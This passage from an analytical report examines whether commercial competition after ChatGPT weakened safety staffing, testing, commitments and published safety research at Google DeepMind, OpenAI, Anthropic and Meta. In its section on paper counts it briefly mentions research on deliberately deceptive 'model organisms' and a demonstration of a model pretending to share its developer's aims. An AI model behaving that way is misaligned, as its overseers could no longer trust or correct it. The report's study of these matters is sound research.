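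The accord makes one important improvement on the 2023 commitments: auditors with access to a company's systems could check what Wang and colleagues could not see from outside. The companies are to hire the auditors by 31 December and have set dates in January for control standards and board reviews, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). How useful the audits are will depend on what the auditors may publish and whether a company can replace one it dislikes. Like the 2023 commitments, the accord does not oblige any company to stop.

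Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning a permanent body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The idea came from Hassabis, who proposed in July that the United States create a mostly industry-funded organisation to test the most powerful models before release. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the plan on 15 September.

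Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create a standards authority modelled on FINRA, the organisation through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. It would set standards for pre-release testing, reporting safety incidents and certifying auditors, and could start work by early 2027 (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). The proposed authority looks weaker than FINRA. American brokers generally have to belong to FINRA, which can fine or expel them, and a federal agency supervises it. The three companies wanted federal oversight too, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support in the Trump administration. Nobody has yet set out what powers the authority would have over a company that ignored it.

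Some smaller competitors suspect that the rules would favor the companies writing them. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He agreed that AI needs guardrails but objected to who would write them. Cohere has a stake in this, and so do the three founders, who can afford testing requirements that might ruin a small rival.

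A membership that is too narrow would create the opposite problem. Meta and many developers of open models are not expected to be covered at first, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. They could come under the standards later if their models became capable enough. The article also reports that public opposition from Zuckerberg and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, helped stall the government's version.

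A working authority could make the second scenario in Anthropic's appendix matter in practice. Anthropic promises to match its competitors' protections only if it has strong evidence of what they are, and certified auditors applying a common standard could supply that evidence. But the scenario applies only if every competitor with a highly capable model meets the standard, so one such competitor outside the system would release Anthropic from the duty to delay.

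## What happened to the safety research the companies publish?

OpenAI has published more about safety since ChatGPT came out, and AI researchers as a whole have published far more. Google DeepMind and Meta have made it harder for their staff to publish research of any kind. It is unclear whether safety takes up a larger share of company research than in 2022, because the companies keep much of their other work secret and people who count papers disagree about what safety research is.

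### Company and university papers, 2020 to 2025

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 by Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and six American universities. Most of the records came from OpenAlex, a free database of research publications. OpenAlex had no Anthropic papers, so the researchers added papers and research posts from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites.

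Strauss and colleagues first searched titles and abstracts for words such as "safety", "bias", "risk" and "testing", which left about half of the papers. They then used an OpenAI language model to filter out most of those, leaving 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, and to sort the rest into eight topics. Many papers had authors from several institutions, so the researchers divided the credit. If two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, OpenAI got credit for half a paper.

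On this measure, safety and reliability made up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'. Counting each paper in full, instead of dividing credit for it, gives about 15% and 12%, so the choice of method makes little difference.

These percentages pool five years of papers, so they don't show whether the share rose or fell after ChatGPT. The company figure mostly describes Google, which wrote 969 of the companies' 1,527 papers after credit was divided. OpenAI had 64 and Anthropic 62. Even if Anthropic had switched from publishing no safety research to publishing only safety research, the company figure would have risen by just four percentage points.

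Yearly figures for each topic show that company papers on alignment and on testing increased sharply, while research on ethics and bias came to be done mainly at universities. The companies' teams changed in a similar way. Meta, for example, broke up the group that had studied the fairness of its algorithms.

Strauss and colleagues also searched for papers on areas where a released product can do harm, including medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and copyright. Only 4% of company papers dealt with any of them. The companies published the equivalent of 8 papers on misinformation, compared with 53 from the universities, and 6 on behaviour such as flattery and persuasion, compared with 16 from the universities. No paper in the sample covered addiction to chatbots or users' relationships with them.

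The universities did not do much better, at 6%, but they lacked the data. Only the companies hold records of what people type into their products and what the models reply.

The companies did publish on one kind of failure after release, with 24 papers on hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and coding errors. That was nearly as many as the universities' 28, although the universities published more than twice as many papers overall. Paying customers quickly notice false answers and broken code, so this safety research also improves the product. Strauss and colleagues think commercial incentives explain much of the pattern, because a paper about harm from a product already on sale can hurt its sales or attract regulators. But they also blame a tradition of thought that treats the model itself as the main source of danger. That tradition is much older than ChatGPT,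 so competition cannot be the whole explanation.

### Eighty papers on safe development

Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, used a much narrower definition, counting only technical research that could help developers build AI systems unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or misuse. They searched a large online archive of papers and the websites of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI for work from January 2022 to July 2024. They read the titles and abstracts themselves and used a language model only to check their categories.

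Of the 80 papers they found, 31 (39%) were on ways to improve training from human feedback, such as having one AI model judge another's answers or having two models argue in front of a human judge. Another 19 (24%) were on interpretability, the study of models' inner workings. Ten were on robustness, or how well a model behaves on unusual inputs, and nine were on tests for dangerous abilities.

Only one paper described a "model organism", a model that researchers deliberately give a bad trait, such as deceptiveness, to study it. No paper was about controlling a model that might be working against its developer, or about the dangers of AI systems interacting with each other.

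The large share for human feedback is unsurprising, since the companies have chatbots to sell. Interpretability is harder to explain that way, because it has so far done less to make products more useful, but it is relatively harmless to publish. A paper on robustness may teach attackers how to defeat a company's defences, so robustness may account for more than 13% of the safety research the companies did.

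Delaney and colleagues also rated how strongly a company's reputation, regulation and the usefulness of its products would encourage each kind of research. They expected little growth in companies' incentives to work on model organisms. Anthropic has since published several such studies, including a demonstration of a model that pretends to share its developer's aims, so commercial incentives predicted its research poorly in this case.

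The study covers 80 papers over two and a half years, which is too small a sample and too short a period to show a trend. Each paper accounts for more than one percentage point. The first version of the study left out some relevant papers because of an error in the code, which the researchers then corrected.

### Did Anthropic's safety share really fall?

*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, posted on a personal website in January 2026, is the only analysis that tried to track the safety share of each company's research over time. It covers 59 posts from OpenAI since 2016, 86 from Anthropic since 2021 and 233 papers that Google DeepMind has listed since 2023. A Gemini model estimated from each title the probability that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else. The author then rounded each safety probability to a yes or a no and fitted a curve for each company.

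The safety share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind and fell steadily at Anthropic. The author called Anthropic's decline the biggest surprise and concluded that its reputation as the safety company came mostly from its work around 2023. But the author admitted that Anthropic might be doing as much safety research as ever, while its product teams, such as the one behind the coding tool Claude Code, had more to announce.

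Readers soon found a more basic problem, which was that the analysis had not covered a separate website where Anthropic publishes many of its alignment posts. One commenter listed 15 missing items and said there were many others. The list included studies of whether models reveal their real reasoning and the results of an exercise in which Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models.

Omissions on that scale could easily create a false trend. Suppose a company puts 25 posts on its main research page in a year, 10 of them about safety. Counting only that page gives a safety share of 40%. If the company also published 15 safety posts elsewhere, the true share is 25 out of 40, or 63%. Anthropic's share may therefore seem to have declined only because the company moved its safety posts to another web address. The author accepted the criticism and planned a new version.

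The rise at OpenAI has some independent support. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) examined 424 articles on OpenAI's website. OpenAI had tagged two news posts from 2022 as about safety, compared with 13 from 2023, 10 from 2024 and 11 from roughly the first half of 2025. Forms of the word "safe" appeared 64 times in the 2022 articles and 687 times in the 2024 articles. Mentions of "alignment", the more technical term, fell from 57 in 2022 to 40 in 2024.

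This is good evidence that OpenAI talked more about safety, but weaker evidence that it did more safety research, because a news post may announce a policy or a partnership rather than research. OpenAI has also changed tags after publication. It first filed one 2023 post under "Safety & Alignment", and the post now appears under "Safety" alone.

### How the topics changed across the field

Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, studied a much larger set of papers, the 69,290 that ten major AI conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. One language model screened the titles and abstracts for papers on safety or ethics, and a related model examined the candidates in more detail. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020, or 0.5% of the total, to 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4%. The share rose sharply between 2023 and 2024, from 1.5% to 4.0%. Conference papers take many months to write and review, so the timing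 fits the idea that ChatGPT and its rivals gave researchers something new to study.

The topics changed too. In 2020, 56% of safety papers were about understanding how models work, but by 2025 only 33% were. Papers on attacking, defending, training and testing models rose from 18% to 60%. Agent foundations, the mathematical theory of how an ideal decision-maker would reason, fell from 18% to less than 1%.

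These percentages overstate how far researchers moved away from understanding models. There were only 34 safety papers in 2020, so 18% means six papers. The number of papers on understanding models rose from 19 to more than 400, while many more researchers began to study jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) and the training that makes chatbots refuse dangerous requests.

Very little of this research was about the dangers that the companies' safety frameworks treat as most serious. Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers from all six years were about biological risk, dangerous-capability tests, deceptive models or the control of untrusted models. However, the companies often publish such work in system cards or on their own websites, which Silva did not include. Silva also did not separate company papers from university papers, so the growth may have happened mostly at universities.

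Silva's main concern was whom safety research protects. In their abstracts, 11% of safety papers mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics papers, and no safety paper named Black communities. Ethics research stayed between 5% and 7% of all papers while safety research overtook it. Someone who shares Sarah Myers West's priorities could accept all these numbers and still deny that research on the most important harms had grown as a share of the total.

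The figures depend heavily on the definition of safety. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) also used a language model to sort papers from many of the same conferences, but it counted robustness and similar work as safety. When Silva compared the two sets of labels, they matched for 81% of the papers that Roytburg and Miller had labeled ethics. Of the 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had labeled safety, only 27% had the same label in Silva's initial screening.

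Disagreement between AI models was a smaller problem. A model from a different company, given the same instructions, made the same decision as Silva's screening model about whether to keep a paper 98% of the time. High agreement is easy to reach, though, because most conference papers obviously have nothing to do with safety or ethics. One of the researchers checked 30 cases in which the two models disagreed and sided with the screening model in only 12. The January 2026 analysis is more prone to this kind of error because its model was given only titles, and a title such as "Activation Oracles" reveals little about the paper's subject.

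### The research nobody outside can count

The biggest problem is that companies choose what to publish, and even perfect labels would not solve it. Companies have a strong reason to hide research that makes their models more capable, because rivals could copy it. If they hide more of that research and publish as much safety research as before, safety's share of published research rises. The table shows this for an invented company that carries out the same 100 projects every year.

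| | Projects | Published while the company is open | Published after it becomes secretive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 20 | 15 | 15 |
| Capabilities | 80 | 60 | 15 |
| Safety share | 20% | 20% | 50% |

The company looks two and a half times as committed to safety, although its researchers are doing the same work as before. This effect could explain some of the rise in OpenAI's safety share. Semafor's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* describes companies as now withholding research that they might once have shared.

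Google DeepMind's figures have the opposite bias. It publishes many papers on biology and other sciences, which it can do without helping OpenAI build a better chatbot. Those papers lower the safety share of its publications relative to a company that works almost entirely on language models.

Companies also hide safety work. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) argues that researchers can publish an attack on a model because it exposes a weakness, while a company gains little from describing its defences in the same detail. Published research may therefore contain many attacks and few defences even if companies use plenty of defences. For example, a count of papers would miss Anthropic's automated checks on its AI agents unless someone wrote a paper about them.

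A commenter on the January 2026 analysis concluded that its question cannot be answered from public sources. The commenter argued that the relevant measure is the share of a company's work on its leading language models that goes to safety, and that companies publish little of that work. The author had expected successful results to appear after about six months, but the commenter replied that the leading companies rarely share research that improves their best models. The commenter is probably right that this share cannot be determined from public sources. Paper counts are more useful for showing which safety topics a company is willing to discuss publicly.

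### Google DeepMind's publication rules

Companies' share of published AI research began to fall before ChatGPT. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026), which covers five AI conferences, found that the share of papers with a company author peaked between 2018 and 2021. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) shows a similar pattern in funding. Industry funded less than 2% of papers in 2015 and more than 11% in 2020, after which the share fell by about a seventh. Some of the decline would therefore probably have happened without competition over chatbots.

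At Google, however, the link with ChatGPT is fairly direct. In February 2023 the company told its AI researchers to hold back papers, according to a Washington Post report quoted by Slashdot (2023) that May.

Google DeepMind went further, the Financial Times reported in April 2025 after speaking to seven current and former scientists at the company (The Next Web, *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO*, 2025). According to their accounts, summarised in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026), papers had to pass a tougher internal review, and some strategically sensitive papers on generative AI had to wait six months. The aim was to keep competitors from benefiting. Google DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing and had updated its policies so that its teams could keep contributing to the wider field.

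Delaying papers on commercially valuable techniques may do little harm to safety research. But the new rules also made it harder to publish studies that could expose weaknesses in Google's products, and finding weaknesses is a large part of what safety researchers do. A paper that shows how to trick Gemini into giving dangerous advice would help every developer, but it would also embarrass Google. Race-to-the-bottom theories predict that companies will hold back this kind of work. The reports don't include how many safety papers the review has stopped, if any. The January 2026 analysis mentions its author's acquaintances in safety research at Google DeepMind, who found it harder to get resources or permission to publish. This fits the newspaper's account but is hearsay.

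Strauss and colleagues did find a steep drop in Google DeepMind's papers on generative AI between 2023 and 2024, a year before the Financial Times report. They suggest that the company may have been withholding papers for competitive reasons, and that it had also changed from a research laboratory into the developer of Gemini. Their figure covers all generative-AI papers, so the number of safety papers may have held steady. Microsoft and three of the six universities also had notable declines. Commercial secrecy would not explain the declines at universities, so something else, perhaps a delay in adding recent papers to the database, may have lowered everyone's numbers.

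Secrecy can also make it harder for companies to hire and keep researchers, many of whom want to publish. One former engineer told Nolan that people who had joined a research laboratory "suddenly" had to build products for Google. In the second quarter of 2023, Google DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left, according to the data company Zeki. By the third quarter of 2026, it hired about two. A quarter of those who left in the preceding year went to Anthropic. Zeki thinks the publication rules may have contributed, but current and former staff also mentioned low morale, large cash offers from rivals and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before they went public. If the rules did drive people away, the need to attract researchers gives companies a reason to publish more, despite the pressure to protect their products.

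Google DeepMind staff say the company restricts both publication and other ways of warning outsiders. Wilkins (2026) reported in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* that employees objected in November 2026 to contracts that limit what they may say in public. The older contracts contain a lifelong ban on criticism, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026). Google replied that new hires sign different contracts and that it does not hold former employees to the ban. Researchers want it to change the old contracts too. Even if Google never enforces the ban, it may deter researchers from talking about papers that failed internal review.

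### What is known about Meta

Paper counts are least helpful for Meta. Delaney and colleagues left it out, as did the January 2026 analysis. Strauss and colleagues counted only 64 Meta papers, the same number as for OpenAI. However, they did not collect papers from Meta's website, and they warned that they had probably underestimated the companies' influence as a result. These studies don't show whether Meta published more or less safety research after ChatGPT.

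Meta's research laboratory, Fundamental AI Research (FAIR), had long been free to share its work. In 2025 Meta began requiring an additional review before FAIR could publish, according to The Information's *A Meta Change on Publishing Research Causes a Stir in Its AI Group*. Meta had been pressing FAIR to contribute to its products and spend less time sharing research that could help competitors. Yann LeCun, who co-founded FAIR in 2013, was so unhappy that he told colleagues in September that perhaps he should quit as its chief scientist.

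The review applied to FAIR's research in general and was not aimed at safety. It came around the time Meta turned away from open weights, so the company was becoming more secretive about its models and the research behind them.

Meta has since hired more people who study AI security. In June 2026 it hired the leaders of Virtue AI, a start-up whose tools find weaknesses in AI systems by attacking them, and block harmful behaviour. One of the founders, Sanmi Koyejo, was to report to the head of FAIR, according to Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* (2026). The hires were meant to help keep products safe and reliable for billions of people, according to an internal memo. Meta could therefore be doing more safety research than it did in 2022 while publishing less of it.

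## Was competition the cause?

Competition probably caused some of the hurried releases and shorter tests that followed ChatGPT. Its effect on safety staffing, written commitments and published research is much harder to establish, because the companies' revenues, their models' abilities and the law all changed in the same four years. Every frontier developer also faced the competition at about the same time, so there is no unaffected company to compare them with.

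The effect of ChatGPT differs from the effect of competition. Even without rivals, a company with a product as popular as ChatGPT would have hired salespeople, attracted regulators and released updates. Google, Anthropic and Meta would probably have eventually competed with OpenAI even if it had never released ChatGPT.

### How large was the shock?

Quartz's *ChatGPT changed the world* (2025) expresses the usual view, that OpenAI "accidentally started an arms race" when it released ChatGPT. The most explicit attempt to estimate how much difference the launch made is in an online exchange from early 2023, under Paul Christiano's forum post *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). Christiano had led OpenAI's work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) until he left in 2021, and he was defending that work against the charge that it had hastened dangerous AI.

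Oliver Habryka replied that ChatGPT alone was worth about $10 billion of extra investment in more capable AI, because it had set Google and Microsoft racing and raised OpenAI's valuation. Christiano at first found this estimate unreasonable. He argued that people had underestimated how good language models already were and would have found out anyway, probably when OpenAI released GPT-4. Habryka then guessed that all investment in AI in 2023 would total $200 billion to $500 billion. Ten billion dollars is only 2% to 5% of that, and Christiano wrote that he was probably happy to agree with such a figure.

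They still disagreed about how much ChatGPT's release had sped up AGI. Christiano thought AGI would arrive one to four weeks later without the release. Habryka estimated eight to 16 weeks, partly because he expected the new money to go more directly into AGI than most AI investment does. When UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million users, he raised his estimate of the release's impact by half.

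The 2% to 5% figure depends heavily on Habryka's guess about the total. Another participant doubted that the big technology companies could spend so much so quickly and suggested they would spend about $50 billion in total, of which $10 billion would be 20%. Everyone in the exchange was guessing, and most of the investment in AI came later.

Total investment is also a poor measure of pressure on safety. A company may cut testing because it fears one rival's launch, even if the industry's spending barely changes. Habryka worried less about the money than about the number of companies competing, and he considered Google and Microsoft much less careful than the leading labs at the time.

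In 2025 Pichai said that "in a different world" Google would probably have launched its chatbot "maybe a few months down the line", because it still had a lot of problems (Goldman, 2025, *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*). OpenAI was planning to release GPT-4 in early 2023 anyway, and Anthropic already had Claude, so without ChatGPT the race would probably have begun a few months later. A delay of a few months is enough to explain why Google released Bard with faults its own staff had reported, but it does little to explain why Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in 2026, because by then a world without ChatGPT would probably have looked much like the real one.

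Competition also kept increasing long after ChatGPT's launch. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) reports that GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model in September 2023. By November 2024, 16 developers had models that beat the original GPT-4 on a popular ranking based only on users' comparisons of two models' answers. OpenAI's best model led Google's by 37 points. Under the ranking's formula, that gave it about a 55% chance of winning a comparison between the two, so customers had little reason to prefer one to the other. OpenAI had updated GPT-4 seven times in less than 20 months, repeatedly doing so soon after a rival took first place.

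November 2022 is therefore better understood as the start of a gradual increase in competition than as a sudden jump. OpenAI's testing record fits this quite well. The company spent six months testing GPT-4, when it had a clear lead, but gave some testers only days with o3, when several rivals were close behind.

Rivalry as a whole may have had a much larger effect than ChatGPT's launch alone. *The AI investment race*, a study published by the Bank for International Settlements, used company accounts to estimate that the race pushes investment about 50% above the level best for society. Both this estimate and Christiano and Habryka's view of ChatGPT could be right.

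### What else changed

A confounder is something other than competition that changed at the same time and could explain the same result. At least six matter here, and they would not all have affected safety effort in the same direction.

| What changed | Staff and resources | Testing and release | Written commitments | Published research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue and company growth | Level up, share down | More money for tests, but more releases to test | Pausing costs more, so weaker promises | More product news, so safety share down |
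| More capable models | Up | Stricter; automation also makes tests faster | More detailed, but harder to keep | More safety findings, more secrecy |
| Public attention | Up | Stricter after visible failures | More promises | More |
| OpenAI's board crisis | Down at OpenAI | Unclear | More formal oversight | Down at OpenAI as researchers leave |
| US policy | Unclear | Little pressure in 2025, more in 2026 | Up in 2023, down in 2025, up in late 2026 | Unclear |
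| Safety laws | Up, for compliance | More documentation | A minimum that companies can't drop | More reports |

Revenue is the hardest of the other possible causes to separate from competition, because ChatGPT created much of the market. Adjusting for revenue would remove one of the ways in which ChatGPT affected safety, but not adjusting would attribute to competition some changes that come with any successful product. The adjustment is probably right for estimating the effect of competition alone. It weakens one of the most popular arguments, that competition caused the fall in the safety share of OpenAI's staff, because that share would have fallen as the company hired salespeople even if nobody else had been selling chatbots.

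More capable models generally need longer testing. A model that can break into computer systems, for example, needs tests and safeguards that GPT-3 did not. The fall in testing time at OpenAI may therefore understate the effect of competition. But automation also makes tests faster, and it would have done so without competition.

Public attention affects what outsiders learn about companies as well as what the companies do. In 2026, several news outlets covered the closure of a seven-person team at OpenAI, a company few people had heard of five years earlier. The number of reported closures could therefore rise even if companies treated their safety teams the same as before.

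The crisis at OpenAI in November 2023 explains the end of the Superalignment team at least as well as competition does, since one of the team's two leaders had voted to fire Altman, who was soon reinstated. However, Korinek and Vipra see the crisis as a sign of tension between OpenAI's mission and its need for revenue, so competition may have contributed to the crisis itself. The crisis also cannot explain why Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in the same month.

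US policy changed direction more than once. The White House obtained the first voluntary commitments in 2023. In January 2025 President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI, and by September 2026 his administration was seeking commitments of its own. Companies' promises followed a similar course, becoming more numerous in 2023 and 2024, weakening somewhat in 2025 and early 2026, and then expanding again to include audits. Competition increased throughout, so on its own it explains the weaker promises better than the stronger ones.

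Safety laws arrived late in the period. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a frontier safety framework. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires companies that sign it to maintain a framework and give the EU's AI Office each update, according to *Silent Revision* (2026). Meta declined to sign the code. New York's RAISE Act followed in December. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes all three measures as requiring developers to make regular private reports, which could cover models used only inside the company.

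All four companies had a framework by February 2025, so these rules did not directly produce the first ones, though some companies may have seen regulation coming. The rules probably help explain why no company has since abandoned its framework. They also make Anthropic's Risk Reports harder to interpret. The law was already moving towards more reporting when the company promised these reports in February 2026, so part of the new openness may be compliance.

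Regulation also complicates the case for a race to the top. In *Two Anthropics*, Dubach argues that similar frameworks at rival companies do not prove that Anthropic led the others to improve, because shared regulatory pressure could have had the same result. Google published its framework just before the Seoul summit and Meta just before the Paris summit, which fits this explanation well.

Even the record of what changed is unreliable. *Silent Revision* collected every public version of 12 developers' frameworks and the companies' own accounts of their revisions. It concluded that outsiders struggle to follow the revisions and that the gaps are not random. If companies are less open about embarrassing changes, comparing old and new commitments will tend to miss some of the weakening.

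### Why there is no clean control group

Researchers often deal with confounders by finding a control group that experienced the other changes but was not affected by the event. They then subtract the control group's change from the affected group's change. The result is called a difference-in-differences estimate.

Here is an invented example, using the safety share of published papers.

| | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT | Change |
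|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 14% | 16% | +2 points |
| Universities | 9% | 12% | +3 points |
| Difference-in-differences | | | −1 point |

The companies' safety share rose from 14% to 16%, while the universities' share rose from 9% to 12%. If the companies would otherwise have followed the same trend as the universities, their share should have reached 17%. On that assumption, competition appears to have reduced the companies' safety share by one percentage point.

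That conclusion depends on using the universities to estimate what would have happened to the companies without ChatGPT. They can't be used that way, because ChatGPT also gave university researchers a new subject. If ChatGPT accounts for, say, two of the universities' three points, the background trend is only one point, and the adjusted estimate for the companies changes from 2 − 3 = −1 to 2 − 1 = +1, with no change to the data in the table.

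The estimate also depends on whether equal growth means equal growth in points or in proportion. The universities' share grew by a third. The same proportional growth would have brought the companies' share to 18.7%, and measured against that figure, the estimate is −2.7 points instead of −1. The data don't show which kind of growth to expect.

The differences between universities and companies also changed after 2022. Companies increasingly withhold research to protect their products, which universities don't usually do. Companies also hire researchers from universities, so a change in one group can cause the opposite change in the other. Universities have no equivalent to companies' staffing, release decisions or safety frameworks.

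Other possible controls have similar problems. China's technology companies rushed to build chatbots after ChatGPT, and smaller American developers were competing for the same customers and staff. Any company that ChatGPT did not affect would almost certainly not have been a frontier developer.

Even with a good control group, a study would have very few cases. Alvarez, Ferman and Wüthrich warn in *Inference with few treated units* (2025) that standard statistical methods can be unreliable when an event affects only one or a few units, even if the whole sample is large. Thousands of papers do not help much if they come from four companies, because a single decision by Google's management can change all of Google's papers.

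*What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) describes one method for such cases, which treats each institution as a single observation. With four companies and six universities, an estimate would have to be about 2.3 times its standard error (a measure of its uncertainty), rather than the usual 1.96 times, to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Comparing two of the companies with the other two would raise the requirement to 4.3 times, so only a very large effect would be significant.

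A later event offered a much better opportunity to study the effects of competition. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) examines Project Glasswing, the programme in which Anthropic gave selected companies access to Mythos Preview to find flaws in their own software. Independent researchers who had been looking for flaws in the same software now had to compete with the model, and none of them had access to it. Some had concentrated on the participating companies' code and others had not, so the study could compare researchers who faced a lot of new competition with researchers who faced little.

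The study also measured each researcher's exposure well before the period it examined. Researchers who have just found an unusual number of flaws will probably find fewer afterwards anyway, and measuring exposure closer to that period could have made this drop look like an effect of the model.

ChatGPT threatened some rivals more than others. Google had the most to lose because most of its revenue came from advertising, while Anthropic had no public product to protect. Google also responded most abruptly, as one would expect if competition was the cause. But the companies also differed in size, age and business, and four companies are too few to separate the effects of those differences from the effect of competition.

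Researchers can remove competition from a formal model, but not from history. In Gan's model, laboratories race faster than a common rule would allow, both because they compete commercially and because each imposes danger on the others. Removing the commercial competition first closes more than 90% of the gap in the probability of catastrophe between racing and coordination. This shows how powerful competition could be under his assumptions, but it is not evidence about what happened after 2022, and it concerns the speed of development rather than safety budgets.

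### DeepSeek and OpenAI's own "code red"

If competition reduces safety effort, later competitive shocks should reduce it too. Two are especially useful tests because they hit OpenAI, which had surprised the other companies in 2022.

The Chinese developer DeepSeek released a powerful reasoning model in January 2025. *How DeepSeek has changed artificial intelligence and what it means for Europe* (Martens, 2025) associates the release with a trillion-dollar shock. Altman wrote on X that OpenAI would bring some releases forward. By the end of April, OpenAI had added a competitor clause to its framework and shortened some of its tests, and both OpenAI and Google had released important models without the usual safety documents.

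The weakening of several kinds of safety effort within about three months of DeepSeek's release is one of the better pieces of evidence for a race to the bottom. But Google and Meta published their frameworks, which depended in some way on rivals' conduct, only about two weeks after the release, and had probably drafted most of the text before it. The reports on OpenAI's shorter tests named Meta, Google and xAI, not DeepSeek, as the competitors it was trying to keep up with. Trump also revoked Biden's executive order on AI in the same week as DeepSeek's release, so companies faced a new rival and a less demanding government at once.

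The second shock came from Google. On 1 December 2025, two weeks after Google released Gemini 3, Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to staff. Google had declared its own over ChatGPT three years earlier. Goldman reports that Altman moved resources to improving ChatGPT and postponed other projects, including advertising. Altman also told staff that OpenAI would release a new reasoning model the following week.

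In a race to the bottom, OpenAI would have tested that model less, but Goldman mentions no change to safety work in describing the memo. The model must also have been nearly finished when Altman wrote the memo, so the code red could have shortened only the last part of its testing. Over the next three months, OpenAI closed its Mission Alignment team but also hired a new head of preparedness. It isn't clear that the code red caused either change.

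Google's emergency in 2022 affected safety staff and product reviews much more visibly than OpenAI's did in December 2025. One possible reason is that Google had slow procedures to cut, while OpenAI had already shortened its tests. Another is that OpenAI found it easier to postpone advertising than safety work. If the first explanation is right, competition would still have reduced OpenAI's safety effort, but before December 2025.

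### Four companies in one market

All four companies faced strong competition, but they responded differently. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026. Bau (2026), an AI researcher, found the decision remarkable because Anthropic's income from coding agents was growing fast and the company was in "cutthroat competition" with OpenAI. If competition determined how companies behave, Anthropic would have sold the model.

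Meta's conduct shows how much the effect of competition depends on a company's circumstances. Korinek and Vipra argue that Meta was a latecomer whose first LLaMA model was clearly behind the best, and that giving models away was the only way for it to matter in the market. Competition thus pushed Meta to publish its weights but gave OpenAI and Google a reason to keep theirs secret, which are very different outcomes for safety.

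The differences between companies show that competition alone did not determine what each company did, though it may still have had an effect. Without OpenAI in the market, Anthropic might have held Mythos Preview back for longer or tested it more.

OpenAI and Anthropic are also not independent cases. When a safety researcher leaves OpenAI for Anthropic, OpenAI's count falls by one and Anthropic's rises by one, so a single move changes the difference between them by two. Comparing the companies this way would therefore exaggerate how differently they responded to the market.

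A company's position in the race may matter more than the number of its rivals. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested this with 338 people playing in pairs. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. Each unsafe choice raised the risk that a player would suffer a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. After five rounds, the game had a 20% chance of ending each round.

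The experiment did not support its main hypotheses. Players facing a maximum risk of 90% chose safety no more often than those facing 60%, and a separate measure of players' willingness to take risks did not predict their choices. Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns. In their fullest analysis, the odds that a player made an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high if a rival had made one in the previous round. Players who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks than players who were ahead, though this result was statistically significant in only some versions of the analysis.

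These patterns resemble parts of the companies' history. Google lowered its standards when it was behind in early 2023, and OpenAI reorganised its Preparedness team while trying to catch up with Anthropic in 2026. But OpenAI also slowed Astra that summer, which a company trying to catch up should have been reluctant to do.

The experiment is weak evidence about the effect of competition itself, because it had no comparison group of players developing the technology without a rival. Also, an unsafe choice could hurt only the player who made it, whereas a frontier developer can harm millions of people who had no say in its decision.

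### What executives say about competition

Executives often say that competition stops them from being more careful. This may be true, and they are in a good position to know. It is also convenient for them, because it shifts the blame for a company's decision to its rivals.

Worries about competition predate ChatGPT. In its 2018 Charter, quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), OpenAI expressed concern that the last stage of AGI development could become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". OpenAI could not have written this to excuse the shorter tests of 2025. But the prediction is not evidence that such a race happened, and a company that expects a race may rush because it expects its rivals to.

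Employees of several AI companies have since made the same argument together. In July 2026, 1,171 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which stated that each company was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI research. They asked the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately slowing the whole field. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's Jared Kaplan. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the number soon passed 1,200 and included people from all four companies.

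Agreement among employees of rival companies is better evidence than one chief executive's complaint, because many of them had little to gain by excusing a competitor. However, they worked in the same industry, read one another's arguments and signed the same text, so the views of the 1,171 signatories are far from independent.

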